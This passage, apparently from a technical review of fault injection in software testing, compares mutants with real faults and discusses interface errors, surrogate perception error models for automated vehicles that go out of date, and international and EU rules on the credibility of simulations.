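Software engineers have studied how realistic injected faults are for much longer, mainly with mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small artificial change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Andrews (2005) concluded from the data available at the time that mutants resemble real faults, while faults inserted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones.

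Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 357 real faults from five Java programs with about 230,000 mutants. They called a real fault coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects the mutants also detects the fault. Common kinds of mutant were coupled to 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no counterpart among mutants. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program each set exercised.

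A developer can learn a lot from mutants about which of two sets of tests is better, although about a quarter of real faults have no equivalent among the common mutants. However, the share of mutants a set detects is not an estimate of the share of real faults it would detect.

Natella and Cotroneo (2013) evaluated a related method less favourably in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*. After more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems, they judged up to 72% of the injected faults unrepresentative. The systems' existing tests consistently caught these faults, so developers would have removed similar ones before release.

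The two results are compatible because they refer to different populations of faults. Just and colleagues compared mutants with faults that developers had found and fixed, while Natella and Cotroneo asked which injected faults resemble those that remain in finished software. Just and colleagues also had to discard every fault that no test could reproduce, and only 357 of 1,179 candidate fixes passed all the checks. Bug reports skew MCP-Injector's fault mix in a similar way. Before calling an injected error realistic, a tester has to decide whether it should represent all the errors the component makes, those that users report, or those that the safeguards miss.

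#### Errors at the boundary between components

*An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) is the closest parallel to perception error models. It tests whether wrong values injected at a component's boundary look like the errors a faulty component produces there. Lanzaro and colleagues put typical programming faults into three widely used software libraries and recorded every resulting error in the data the libraries shared with the main program.

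The faults corrupted much more data than the single bits or bytes that testers usually change. When a library returned an error code, it had almost always also corrupted some shared data. Lanzaro and colleagues concluded that existing models of interface errors were unsuitable for imitating software faults, and that testers should inject the error code and the corrupted data together.

Tests of agents often have the same gap. A proxy that returns an error message without contacting the real server leaves the server's data untouched. But a real payment tool can charge the customer and then time out before it confirms the charge. An agent that repeats the call would then charge the customer twice, even though the same retry is correct in the test. To cover such cases, the tester has to inject the side effect along with the error message.

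### When a surrogate goes out of date

A surrogate describes the component as it was when its errors were recorded. Three kinds of change can make the surrogate wrong, and they need different remedies.

The component itself may change. A new version of a detector can have a better accuracy score but a different pattern of errors, for example half as many misses, each lasting three times as long. Testing a planner with the old surrogate would then expose it to too many brief misses and too few long ones. If the sensors stay the same, engineers can fairly easily run the new version on the old recordings, whose labels are still valid, and fit the surrogate again. If the cameras move or the manufacturer replaces them, the old recordings no longer match what the car's cameras would record. *Beyond the Benchmark* reports that StreamPETR's accuracy was close to zero without corrections for the new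 vehicle's cameras.

The conditions may also change while the component stays the same. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain, and a tenth of the recordings are from rainy days. The average miss rate is 2.8%, but it would be 5.2% in a city where it rains 40% of the time. A surrogate that takes the weather as an input adjusts when the simulator makes it rain more often, while one without that input stays at 2.8%. If the recordings used to fit them include no snow, neither surrogate has a basis for predicting errors in snow.

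The third change is easy to overlook because it happens downstream. If the recordings come from a cautious driver who stayed 30 m behind other vehicles and a new planner follows at 12 m, the simulation will run the surrogate in situations that hardly occur in its data. The surrogate will still produce an output, with no indication that little data supports it. A simple precaution is to log how many recorded examples lie close to each test situation, and to distrust both failures and successes where there are few.

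Operators update their tools independently of the agent, so a tool can change without notice and a tester may be injecting recorded error messages that the server no longer sends. Xu and Wu found that, with some faults, the wording alone can decide whether an agent recovers. Recordings of tools are also harder to reuse than recordings of traffic. A new detector can process old camera images, but an old request to a booking system may refer to a flight that has already left. The tester usually has to set up a test account and make fresh calls.

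### Rules on the credibility of simulations

Regulators of automated vehicles accept simulation as part of the evidence for safety, so they need criteria for when to trust it. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), listed as UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and continue to monitor it in service. They must also ensure that test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

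Under these rules, simulation supplements other kinds of evidence rather than replacing them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft companion regulation, describes safety validation as a combination of track tests, real-world tests and simulations. According to the summary, the draft relies on the manufacturer's overall safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures.

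The European Union has had rules of this kind since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, has a part on assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the models and programs that make up a simulation. That part sets out the components of the assessment and the documents a manufacturer must supply. An amendment dated 3 March 2026 (European Commission, 2026) requires manufacturers to extend parts of their safety management to suppliers and service providers through formal arrangements. These arrangements could help manufacturers that buy their perception software keep their surrogates up to date, since they need to hear about every update.

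A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the error model that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted, the limitations would include phantoms, which are detections of objects that aren't there. An inspector could then see that the simulation provides no evidence about braking for phantoms.

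Such a list does not specify how close the match has to be. A UN working party is discussing wider use of virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones, and the open issues recorded by GlobalAutoRegs include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. Until regulators agree on those, a manufacturer and an inspector could disagree about whether, for example, 63 collisions with a surrogate and 60 with the detector are close enough.
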